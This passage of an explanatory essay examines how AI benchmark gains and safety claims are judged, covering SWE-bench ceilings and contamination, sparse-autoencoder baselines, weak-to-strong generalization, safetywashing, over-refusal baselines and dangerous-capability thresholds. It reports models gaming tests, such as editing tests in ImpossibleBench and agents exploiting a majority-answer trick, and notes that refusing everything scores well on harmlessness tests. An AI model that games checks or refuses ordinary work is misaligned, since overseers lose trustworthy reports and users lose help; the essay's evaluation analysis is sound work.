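Miller considers resampling unnecessary for plain averages but allows it for more complicated quantities. The share of headroom is one, since the baseline appears in both its numerator and its denominator. The method, known as the bootstrap, works as follows:

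1. For each task, record three values: whether the old model solved it, whether the new one did, and whether a correct solution can pass.
2. Draw 500 tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep the three values of each task together.
3. Calculate the baseline, new score, ceiling and share for this draw.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the shares.

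If the 85 tasks that both models failed in the made-up split are the 82 defective ones and three sound ones, the share is 30/43, or 70%, with an interval of roughly 49% to 85%. If all 500 tasks are sound, the share is 24%, with an interval of roughly 14% to 34%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the doubt about the ceiling matters more here than the sampling error. A resampled interval leaves out that doubt if every draw uses the same verdicts on the 82 tasks. An analyst can report one interval for each plausible ceiling, or assign each doubtful task a probability of being passable and redraw its status in each resample.

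The share of the headroom that a gain covers becomes unstable as the baseline approaches the ceiling. When the headroom is 25.1 points, moving the ceiling by one point changes the share covered by a 6-point gain by about one percentage point. When the headroom is 8.7 points, the same gain covers 69%, which falls to 62% if the ceiling is one point higher and rises to 78% if it is one point lower. If the next model then improves from 80.9% to 81.9%, it covers 37% of the headroom under a ceiling of 83.6%, but 27% if the ceiling is one point higher and 59% if it is one point lower. One point is only five tasks, and engineers could easily disagree about that many.

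Only 13 or 14 tasks separate 80.9% from 83.6%, and a random resample could easily contain 7 or 20 of them. If the baseline model also passed some tasks that the auditors had called impossible, the headroom can be zero or negative in some resamples. When it is zero, the share of headroom gained is undefined. Reporting only the gain in points is better when the interval for the headroom comes close to zero.

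### Scores above 83.6%

Anthropic reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model scored 93.9%, averaged over five trials, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. With a ceiling of 83.6%, that 13.1-point gain would be 468% of the 2.8 points of headroom. By 1 September, Claude Opus 5 led the Vals AI leaderboard with 97.0%, or 485 tasks. It must have passed at least 67 of the 82 defective tasks, even if it solved all 418 others. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark.

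Others had also expected the scores to level off. A comment on the LessWrong post *claude mythos system card preview* describes a method for converting SWE-bench Verified scores into the length of task a model can complete half the time. The commenter had never published the method, because the benchmark seemed to saturate well below 100% and the results depended on the saturation point, which was unknown. The new score of 93.9%, if taken at face value, raised the estimate from 6 hours to 34, but the commenter had not been sure a score that high was possible.

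Luck alone is an implausible explanation for scoring above the estimated ceiling here, given the five-trial average and the 17 entries above 83.6% on Vals AI's leaderboard. Lenient tests are also an unlikely explanation, because they could lift a score above the ceiling only on tasks that the auditors had counted as impossible, and most of those have tests that are too strict.

Models can also find the solution during the test. Each task comes from a real project whose later history contains the human fix, so Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks network access. Vals AI says it uses isolated containers but doesn't mention either of these precautions, though it may have taken them.

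Contamination is harder to exclude. Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the human one and estimate the probability that it had been memorised. It then removed each task on which any attempt by any compared model looked suspicious. At a strict setting, which removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points, so memorisation doesn't explain most of it. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of the harder tasks, because putting the suspicious tasks back lowered the older models' scores but not its own. The check is also weakest on the tasks that matter most for the ceiling, those whose tests require an unstated function name, because a model needs to remember only that name and the rest of its solution can look original.

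The remaining explanation is that the ceiling was set too low, because capable systems can often guess what the tests require. Scores by difficulty offer some support for this. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88% of the tasks that should take a person under 15 minutes, 75% of those that should take up to an hour, and 40% of those that should take one to four hours. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 97%, 95% and 98%. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain its few remaining failures, so those tasks may well really be impossible, which would put the ceiling slightly above its score of 96.2%. But the one-to-four-hour group has only 42 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved only 90% of them, and memorised solutions would also make scores more similar across the groups.

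Nobody has published how many of the 82 tasks the leading models pass by inference and how many from memory. If 97% is attainable without having seen the answers, the 6-point gain was at most 27% of the headroom. The 69% figure assumes that no legitimate system could pass any of the 82 tasks, which now looks very unlikely.

At this level, the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better. The top three models on the leaderboard solved 485, 482 and 481 tasks. Even if the first model solved every task the third did plus four more, chance alone would produce a difference at least that lopsided between equally good models one time in eight.

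### Finding a lower limit for the ceiling

The number of tasks that at least one system has solved is a lower limit for the ceiling, provided that guessing and contamination are not a concern. In the made-up split above, the two models together solved 415 different tasks. A total above 418 would have contradicted the ceiling of 83.6% (418 tasks), even though neither model exceeded it alone.

*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (Epoch AI, 2025) counts the problems that models have solved at least once. FrontierMath consists of difficult mathematics problems whose answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are very rare. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. Across all the models and runs that Epoch AI had collected by October 2025, 165 of 290 problems (57%) had been solved at least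 once.

The lower limit can be far below the ceiling. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for as many as 10%, which implies a ceiling of at least 90%. The gap between 57% and 90% consisted of sound problems that no model had solved yet. The method would be useless on a four-option test, where repeated guessing eventually gets every question right.

### The 31 nearly impossible tasks

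OpenAI first suspected contamination because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the audit had judged almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2 percentage points of the benchmark, slightly more than the gain from 74.9% to 80.9%.

In one of these tasks, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, along with a prediction that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The model was using information from after the repair, which is contamination for the purposes of the test, although a programmer who follows Django closely might know the same thing.

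OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced some of the human repairs or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of one repair from the task's ID alone. These models were clearly trained on some of the material, but OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks were affected. A model that recalls a solution under persistent questioning also may not use it when working on the task normally.

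GPT-5.2's 31 passes prove that the "almost impossible" tasks could sometimes be passed. The model did not necessarily remember all 31 solutions, since it could have inferred some of the requirements from the surrounding code. The passes are also not direct evidence about the two models behind the 6-point gain.

They do expose a flaw in subtracting a score from a ceiling of 83.6%. Suppose a model passes 380 tasks, including 31 of the defective ones. The subtraction leaves 38 tasks of headroom, but the model has solved only 349 of the 418 sound tasks, so 69 remain. If both models in the original comparison had passed the same 31 defective tasks, the gain would be 30 of 74 tasks, or 41% of the headroom on sound tasks. If only the newer model had passed them, its score on the sound tasks would not have risen. Scoring both models on only the 418 sound tasks, where the ceiling is close to 100%,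 fixes this.

Experimenters can deliberately create impossible tasks to detect cheating. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. An honest system scores zero, so every pass reveals a shortcut, such as editing the tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one variant. Hiding the tests reduced the passes to nearly zero. The tests in SWE-bench Verified are hidden, so this kind of cheating probably explains little of the scores above 83.6%.

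### Correcting labels to detect memorised answers

When auditors correct an answer key, they can rescore the models' stored answers and see which models lose marks. A model that had memorised the old key would lose credit for repeating its errors, while one that had worked out the answers would mostly gain marks.

Philippov and colleagues made this comparison for their word-sense test. Three lexicographers independently reviewed 363 suspicious items. They removed 56 and relabelled 211 others. One of the labels they changed had defined "week" in "the past week" as seven days starting on a Sunday. The table shows how the 211 changes affected four systems' scores. ConSeC and BEM are older systems that learned the task from labelled text.

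| System | Marks gained | Marks lost | Wrong under both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 190 | 5 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 177 | 17 | 17 |
| ConSeC | 113 | 79 | 19 |
| BEM | 95 | 79 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 had given the old, wrong label on only five of these items, but this is weak evidence against a memorised key because Philippov and colleagues had used GPT-5.5 to choose the items. They sent an item to the lexicographers only if at least six of eight GPT-5.5 configurations disagreed with its old label. The count was therefore almost guaranteed to be low, since an item whose wrong label GPT-5.5 had memorised would normally not have been reviewed.

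The result for Claude Fable 5 is better evidence because its developer released it after the selection. It matched the old label on 8% of the corrected items, compared with 37% for ConSeC. (Another Claude model answered 18 of the 211 items because Fable 5's content filter had blocked them.) But if both models had memorised the same wrong labels, those items would be missing from the sample. The lexicographers kept the old label on 96 of the items they reviewed, so they were not simply agreeing with the models. Correcting a random sample of the key, chosen without using any model's answers, would be a stronger test.

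The same method would work for the defective programming tasks. Auditors could change the unstated function name in the tests, add the new name to the description, and run the models again. A model that kept using the old name despite the description would probably be relying on memory.

### A template for reporting a gain

Miller recommends publishing the number of questions and the standard error of each score and, when comparing models, also the paired difference, its interval and the correlation between the models' results. The template below adds the two reference points, with the SWE-bench Verified case as an example.

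| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Test, number of questions and groups, any questions left out | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks from 12 projects; one score may cover only 477 |
| Baseline and how it was set | 74.9%, the best score six months earlier, apparently in the developer's own setup |
| New score and how it was set | 80.9%, apparently in another developer's setup |
| Ceiling and how it was set | 83.6% if none of the 82 defective tasks can be passed, 100% if all can; engineers read 138 tasks |
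| Gain, with 95% interval | 6.0 points (0.9 to 11.1, treating the scores as separate samples) |
| Share of headroom for each plausible ceiling, with 95% interval | 69% with a ceiling of 83.6%, 24% with 100%; the intervals require results for each task |
| Passes on defective questions | Not published for these two models |
| Attempts per question, and how many prompts or runs the score was chosen from | Not given with the two scores |

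The last row matters because the best score from many runs is partly luck, like the best score among many guessers. If the results for each question are public, readers can fill in most of the other gaps and recalculate the share when a later audit changes the ceiling.

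## Judging whether a safety method adds anything

Claims that a method makes models safer or easier to understand need the same comparisons as claims about capability. The most thoroughly examined case comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple network that rewrites a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept people can name. They could then detect the concept by checking whether the feature is active, and steer the model towards it by turning the feature up.

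Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so most researchers had judged SAEs by indirect measures, such as how accurately the features reproduce the activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on a practical task instead. They built probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B, an open model, on 113 yes/no tasks. For the baselines, they tried ten settings for each of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. The SAE probes applied logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

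The team wanted to know whether someone who already had the five methods would gain by adding SAE probes. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two picks on test data. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also did not help on average when training examples were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. With noisy labels, or test texts that differed from the training texts, SAE probes did worse than plain logistic regression. One feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on their French translations (guessing scores 0.5).

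Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had at first used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the whole-text version, the share of tasks that SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text too, by learning which tokens to weight most. The share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the SAE wins had depended on a weak baseline.

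The study did find one possible advantage. A feature that responds to ungrammatical text conflicted with many labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Logistic regression also revealed the bad labels, but the single feature classified the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately, perhaps because it was harder to fit to the errors in the training labels. The corrected labels came from a majority vote of three language models, so they contain errors too.

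Kantamneni and colleagues describe their work as one data point rather than a verdict on SAEs, and accept that better-tuned SAE probes might win. Gallifant and colleagues had already reported that SAE probes won on safety-related datasets, though only against probes that read a single token.

### Steering with a prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting and steering concepts on two sizes of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is low if any one rating is low. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

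| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |

"Difference in means" takes the model's average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts its average activations on texts without it. It takes a few lines of code, and it beat SAEs at both tasks.

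The detection results mostly reflect the information each method was given. Difference in means used 144 labelled examples per concept, while the plain SAE relied on a published label that an automatic pipeline had written for one of its features. If that label was wrong, the feature detected something other than the intended concept. Using the same examples to choose the feature raised the SAE's advantage over guessing from 44% to 94% of that of difference in means. However, counting words did about as well, so the detection test does not require much understanding of the model's internals. Better feature selection did not improve steering, where prompting scored more than five times as high as either SAE version.

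Wu and colleagues themselves blamed part of the poor SAE performance on bad feature labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?*, which they call a partial rebuttal. They matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only the best matches. On several of the forums, steering with these features scored about as high as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting.

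The comparison with LoRA is flawed because the LoRA score came from the original experiment, which used more awkward concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun LoRA on their own. When they reran prompting, its score rose clearly, possibly because the new labels were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. They also kept only the best-matched features, so the result applies only to concepts for which a good feature exists, and a user may want a different concept.

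They object that prompting is an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow prompts. But it is the right baseline for a claim that SAEs are a useful way to control a model. Jørgensen and Hansen are more interested in whether a feature's label describes what the feature does, and a randomly chosen feature is a better baseline for that. Features chosen by their method steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels.

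### Random features

Another check is to score an SAE that has learned very little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. One version fixed the direction that each feature adds to the activations, and another fixed the pattern that triggers each feature. A third let the directions move no more than about 37 degrees from a random start.

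These baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 on how well a language model could describe what activates a feature, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the baselines had 86% of the trained SAEs' advantage over guessing on that test.

Most of these close results come from the third version, which had considerable room to learn. Fully fixed directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, so that test does detect some of what training adds. Probing does not, since at one setting fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by chance.

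Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs. They also made artificial activations from known features. On these, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses artificial data for both the baseline, which is a randomised or shuffled SAE, and the ceiling, which is a perfect SAE built from the true features. A benchmark that cannot separate these two cannot rank the real SAEs between them.

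### Performance gap recovered

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying this with a weak model in the role of the human supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, then train a large model, the student, on the labels that the small one produces. They also train a copy of the large model on correct labels and call its score the strong ceiling. The measure of success is

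performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

This is the share of headroom with the weak supervisor as the baseline. In the best-known result from 2023, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, and it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. To get this result, they added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions.

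The strong ceiling is not a ceiling in the sense used so far, because it is only the score that one training method happened to reach. If the researchers train that model badly, the student looks better. The same happens if they measure the weak supervisor badly, for example with code that misses some of its correct answers. In this made-up example, the student is the same in every row:

| Case | Weak supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | Gap recovered |
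|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three measured well | 60 | 70 | 80 | 50% |
| Strong ceiling poorly trained | 60 | 70 | 74 | 71% |
| Supervisor's score too low | 50 | 70 | 80 | 67% |
| Both errors | 50 | 70 | 74 | 83% |

A supervisor that really is worse also gives the student worse labels, but the share of the gap recovered can still rise. With a ceiling of 80, if the supervisor's true score falls from 60 to 50 and the student's falls from 70 to 66, the share recovered rises from 50% to 53%.

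The formula also leaves out the alternatives to weak supervision. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds as a baseline the strong model trained directly on the small set of correct labels. If that model scored 72 in the example, using the weak supervisor instead would have lowered the score by two points. When no correct labels exist, the natural alternative is the strong model with a good prompt and no training. If it already scored 69, the weak labels would have added one point, even though the formula counts half the gap as recovered.

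In 2026 Anthropic used the measure as a target for AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents looked for better training methods for a pair of small open models. The task was to predict which chat reply people prefer. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

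The human result is a weak baseline for claiming that the agents are better researchers. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people have only 336 hours between them in a week, including nights. The people also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 93%, combined 16 trained copies of the student. If the strong ceiling came from a single copy, some of that recovery came from averaging.

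Results on other tasks are better evidence, because the agents had not developed their methods there. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where it was about double the human baseline. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had recovered 78% of the original gap and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the larger model's own judgements well enough, and they tried only one method.

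Some agents raised the score without any weak supervision. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and had the student model pick it. The team detected and disqualified such entries. A baseline that always picks the most common answer would have shown in advance how much of the gap this trick could close.

### General capability as a baseline

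Many safety scores rise when a developer simply trains a larger model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely such scores follow general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models one capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, weighted so that the score varied as much as possible between models. They computed the rank correlation between that score and the score on each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher means safer.

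| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising strong models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
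| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined track capability closely. They compare each safety benchmark's correlation with a combined capability score to the average correlation between pairs of capability benchmarks, 67.5%. That baseline is too low, because a combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark. The combined score accounts for 70.8% of the variance in the 12 capability benchmarks, so a typical one correlates with it at about √0.708, or 84%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come close to that level, so they behave almost like ordinary capability tests.

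We can use the correlations as a baseline by predicting each model's safety score from its capability. Suppose that, among existing models, a safety score rises by 2 points for every unit of capability. A new model is 5 units more capable than its predecessor and scores 12 points higher on safety. Capability alone predicts 10 of those points, which leaves 2 for the developer's new safety training.

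The same adjustment is necessary when a safety score is negatively correlated with capability. Making a model more capable lowers its WMDP score, which is why Ren and colleagues consider the benchmark hard to misuse. It also means that a developer could raise the score by releasing a weaker model. A method for removing dangerous knowledge should leave a model safer than others of equal capability.

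The choice of measure can matter more than the subject of the test. Ren and colleagues scored the same models' confidence in their answers in two ways. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, had a 20.1% correlation. A model that is right 90% of the time and always says "90%" is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%". Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, because the Brier score also improves when a model is right more often. The Brier score is still suitable for comparing two calibration methods on one model, where accuracy stays the same.

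A safety property can improve with capability and still matter. A medical chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions is safer for its users, whether the improvement came from safety research or a bigger training run. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that safety researchers should pay less attention to problems that shrink as models grow and work on the ones that persist. This advice is sound only if the improvement continues and is large enough, and a correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't establish either. Stronger models may also have had more safety training, and adjusting for capability would then remove some of that training's effect. The raw score is the right one for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use, and the capability-adjusted score is the right one for deciding whether a safety method deserves credit for an improvement.

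The adjustment is also imprecise. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 40%, but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value from about 0% to 68%. Allowing for similar models from the same developer would widen that range. Correlations from small samples can be unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation between one measure of safety judgement and MMLU fell from 0.85 with their first nine models to 0.16 with 20.

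Subtracting the effect of capability from safety scores doesn't leave a single measure of safety. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same safety concept often don't rank models consistently, unlike those labelled with the same capability. Each safety benchmark therefore needs its own prediction of the score expected from capability alone.

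### Refusing everything

Many harmlessness tests give a model harmful requests and count how many it carries out. A model that refuses every request, even harmless ones, gets a perfect score. Reports of harmlessness should include this model as a baseline and give the share of ordinary requests that each system completes, which is zero for the model that always refuses.

With those two figures, it is easy to construct a stronger baseline that refuses requests at random. Suppose the starting model declines 60% of harmful requests and completes 98% of ordinary ones. If a program in front of it blocks a random fraction *r* of all requests, then

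harmful requests declined = 60 + 40*r*  and  ordinary requests completed = 98(1 − *r*)

Blocking three quarters of requests at random raises the share of harmful requests declined to 90% and lowers the share of ordinary requests completed to 24.5%. A safety method that also declines 90% of harmful requests but completes 80% of ordinary ones can clearly tell the two apart, whereas one that completes only 25% does barely better than random blocking.

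A low rate of harmful actions can also come from incompetence. Wang and colleagues ran AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful multi-step task an agent completes. The safest of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.89 out of 1 for safety but was also one of the weakest on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The safety score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, although the benchmark records refusals separately. Incompetence can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral Nemo scored even lower on GPQA and only 0.35 for safety. Giving the agents harmless tasks of similar difficulty would help separate the two causes.

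The same trivial policy can also score well on tests where a model judges the safety of others. In R-Judge, the model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. That beats five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested, all of which could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Llama 3.1 8B came close to this policy, calling 96% of the safe records unsafe, and its published rates imply an F1 of about 0.70. OpenAI's o3-mini had almost the same F1, 0.702, though it wrongly flagged only 3% of the safe records and missed nearly half of the unsafe ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.52 for Llama and 0.76 for o3-mini, compared with 0.50 for always giving the same answer.

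### Random agents and selected games

MACHIAVELLI measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games, where an agent earns points by choosing what its character does. Its developers reported that an agent trained to maximise points behaved less morally than one that chose at random, and that language models could earn more points than the random agent while doing less harm.

The first result depends on the choice of games. The benchmark has 134 games, but the published averages cover only 30, which the developers picked because agents trained for points behaved badly in them. Picking games this way can produce a difference that doesn't exist across the full set. Suppose training has no average effect on harm, but the difference between the trained agent and the random agent varies across games with a standard deviation of 10 points. In the 30 games with the largest increases,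 the trained agent would appear about 13 points more harmful.

Games in which points and morals conflict are the right ones for testing whether a method keeps an agent honest under temptation, and comparing several methods on the same 30 games is fair. But results from these games can't support a claim about maximising points in general, which would require the averages for all 134 games or a random sample of them.

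A random agent's behaviour also depends on the options that the games' writers provided, so it is not a fully neutral reference. If three of the four options in a scene are harmful, it does harm 75% of the time, and an agent that does so 60% of the time looks like an improvement. If only one option is harmful, an agent that picks it 30% of the time looks worse than random. Beating the random agent on both points and harm is evidence of some skill, but it is little evidence that an agent behaves acceptably. To judge that, one could compare the agent with people who play the same games with instructions to behave decently.

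The two kinds of trained agent also had very different preparation. The agent that maximised points practised each game for 50,000 steps, or roughly 500 complete games, and judging by the code, it may have played 16 times as many. The language models had no practice, saw only the current scene and had no memory of earlier ones. Any difference between them could come from the practice, the memory or the type of agent, as well as from the pursuit of points. Researchers could isolate the effect of pursuing points by training two copies of one agent on the same games for the same length of time, rewarding one for points and the other at random.

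## Judging whether a model has a dangerous capability

When a developer tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computers, it hopes for a low score. This reverses its incentive to fix most of the errors described so far. In an ordinary test, a wrong answer key makes a new product look worse than it is, so the developer has good reason to find and fix it. In a test for a dangerous capability, the same error makes the model look safer than it is, and the developer has little to gain from looking for it. OpenAI has warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments for considering a system safe enough to use.

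| Flaw in the test | Effect on a claim of progress | Effect on a claim of safety |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer keys | Hides part of the gain | Hides danger |
| Weak elicitation of the new model | Hides part of the gain | Hides danger |
| Reporting the best of many runs | Exaggerates the gain | Errs on the side of caution |
| Contamination | Exaggerates the gain | Errs on the side of caution |
| Human experts with too little time | Exaggerates the model's lead over people | Errs on the side of caution |

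Some practices that would be suspect in a product announcement are therefore sensible here. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for chemical and biological risks, it ran the automated tests on several versions of the model saved during training and reported the highest score. It also included a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal would count as a failure. But in the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic notes that that model's helpful-only version still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks.

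### Rule-out thresholds

A rule-out threshold is a score below which a developer treats a capability as absent. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a LessWrong forum post on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests, gives two conditions for ruling out a capability this way. The test must be clearly easier than carrying out the real threat, and the model must clearly fail it. Defective questions undermine the second condition because they can make a model fail even if it has the ability.

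Suppose the threshold for judging a model dangerous is 80%, but a quarter of the questions are unanswerable. Even a perfect model would score only 75%, so every model would be judged safe. More generally, if a fraction *d* of the questions is defective and earns no credit, a model has to answer a fraction *T*/(1 − *d*) of the sound questions correctly to reach a threshold *T*.

| Defective questions | Accuracy on sound questions needed to reach 80% | Needed to reach 50% |
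|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 89% | 56% |
| 20% | 100% | 63% |
| 25% | Impossible | 67% |

Guessing reduces the effect on multiple-choice tests. With four options, the perfect system would gain another 6 points by guessing on the unanswerable questions and reach 81%, just over the threshold. Long tasks make the effect worse. If a task has ten steps that must all pass, and each step's check has a 3% chance of rejecting correct work, a perfect system completes the task only 74% of the time.

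A developer who knows the ceiling can correct the threshold by multiplying it by the ceiling. With a ceiling of 75%, the 80% threshold becomes 60%. Removing the defective questions and scoring the model on the rest is better still.

### An 80% line in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives explicit thresholds for two long virology tasks. A score below 50% rules out the capability, a score above 80% counts as evidence of it, and a score in between calls for more testing. The wide middle range gives some protection against defective questions. A model that earns 60% on sound questions would fall below 50% only if more than a sixth of the questions were defective. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one task and 90% on the other, both well above the rule-out threshold.

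Four months later, Claude Mythos 5 scored 77% on the first task, down from 81% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers rather than a real loss of ability, since the answers often skipped small steps that explicitly earn points under the scoring rubric. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 89% on this task, higher than six later models, including Mythos 5. The score evidently depends on a model's writing style as well as its knowledge.

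The 77% figure did not affect any decision, because Anthropic already treats these models as possibly having the capability and applies safeguards. But a developer that used 80% as its rule-out threshold would have concluded that Mythos 5 lacked the capability.

Anthropic has also acknowledged defects in some of its tests. It dropped a set of biology questions from the Mythos Preview card, partly because of concerns about the task specifications and the scoring code, and said the questions had played only a very limited role in earlier assessments. In September it announced that it would retire another biosecurity test. That test's automatic scoring may, on some criteria, reject valid approaches and pass designs that wouldn't work. Even the lower of its two alarm levels requires success on all ten items. If the scoring code wrongly rejected one valid design in ten, a perfect system with one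 attempt per item would pass all ten only about 35% of the time.

Developers can also change their thresholds. In another Anthropic test, biologists use the model to write a laboratory protocol, and graders count how many of 18 critical failures it contains. The threshold for alarm used to be an average below 4.5 failures. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered it to 1.8, saying this better represents the obstacles people face when they carry out a protocol. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6, so the change didn't affect that result. Two months later, the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3, which would have been below the old threshold. Anthropic's reason may be a good one, but readers can only judge the change if developers keep publishing results against the old threshold too.

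### Thresholds taken from human scores

Many thresholds come from a human baseline, the score of people who took the same test. On VCT, a virology test with images, Anthropic counts the threshold as reached if the model matches the experts' average of 22.1%. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3% and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Like the validators' scores on GPQA, the expert average is not a ceiling. If the experts were rushed or poorly motivated, the threshold is also too low, and a model can reach it before matching what the experts are capable of.

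A test can't rule out a dangerous capability once a model has reached the score meant to signal concern. According to a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, developers could until recently point to biology benchmarks on which models did worse than experts. Models now beat the experts on most of these benchmarks.

The choice of statistic also affects how hard a human baseline is to beat. On a test of analysing and designing biological sequences, Anthropic compares its models with 57 people from the leading edge of the US labour market. It sets one mark at the 75th percentile of the human scores and a higher one at the best human score. A model passes a mark if its average score over eight attempts is above that mark. The higher mark is hard to reach because the best human score probably reflects both skill and luck, while averaging evens out the model's luck. On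 the design task, one of Mythos 5's eight attempts beat the best human score, but its average did not.

The conditions were similar but not identical. The people were told to spend at most two to three hours, while the models had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The human results go back to 2018, so some participants presumably worked with older software. In another run, the models had 24 hours of tool use and could read eight earlier attempts and their scores. Anthropic rightly says this run is not comparable with the human results.

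On another set of biology questions, Opus 4.6 scored 60% overall, while PhDs who answered only a subset scored 14%, which served as a preliminary human baseline. Both should have answered the same questions, because the subset may have been harder than the rest, which would explain part of the gap.

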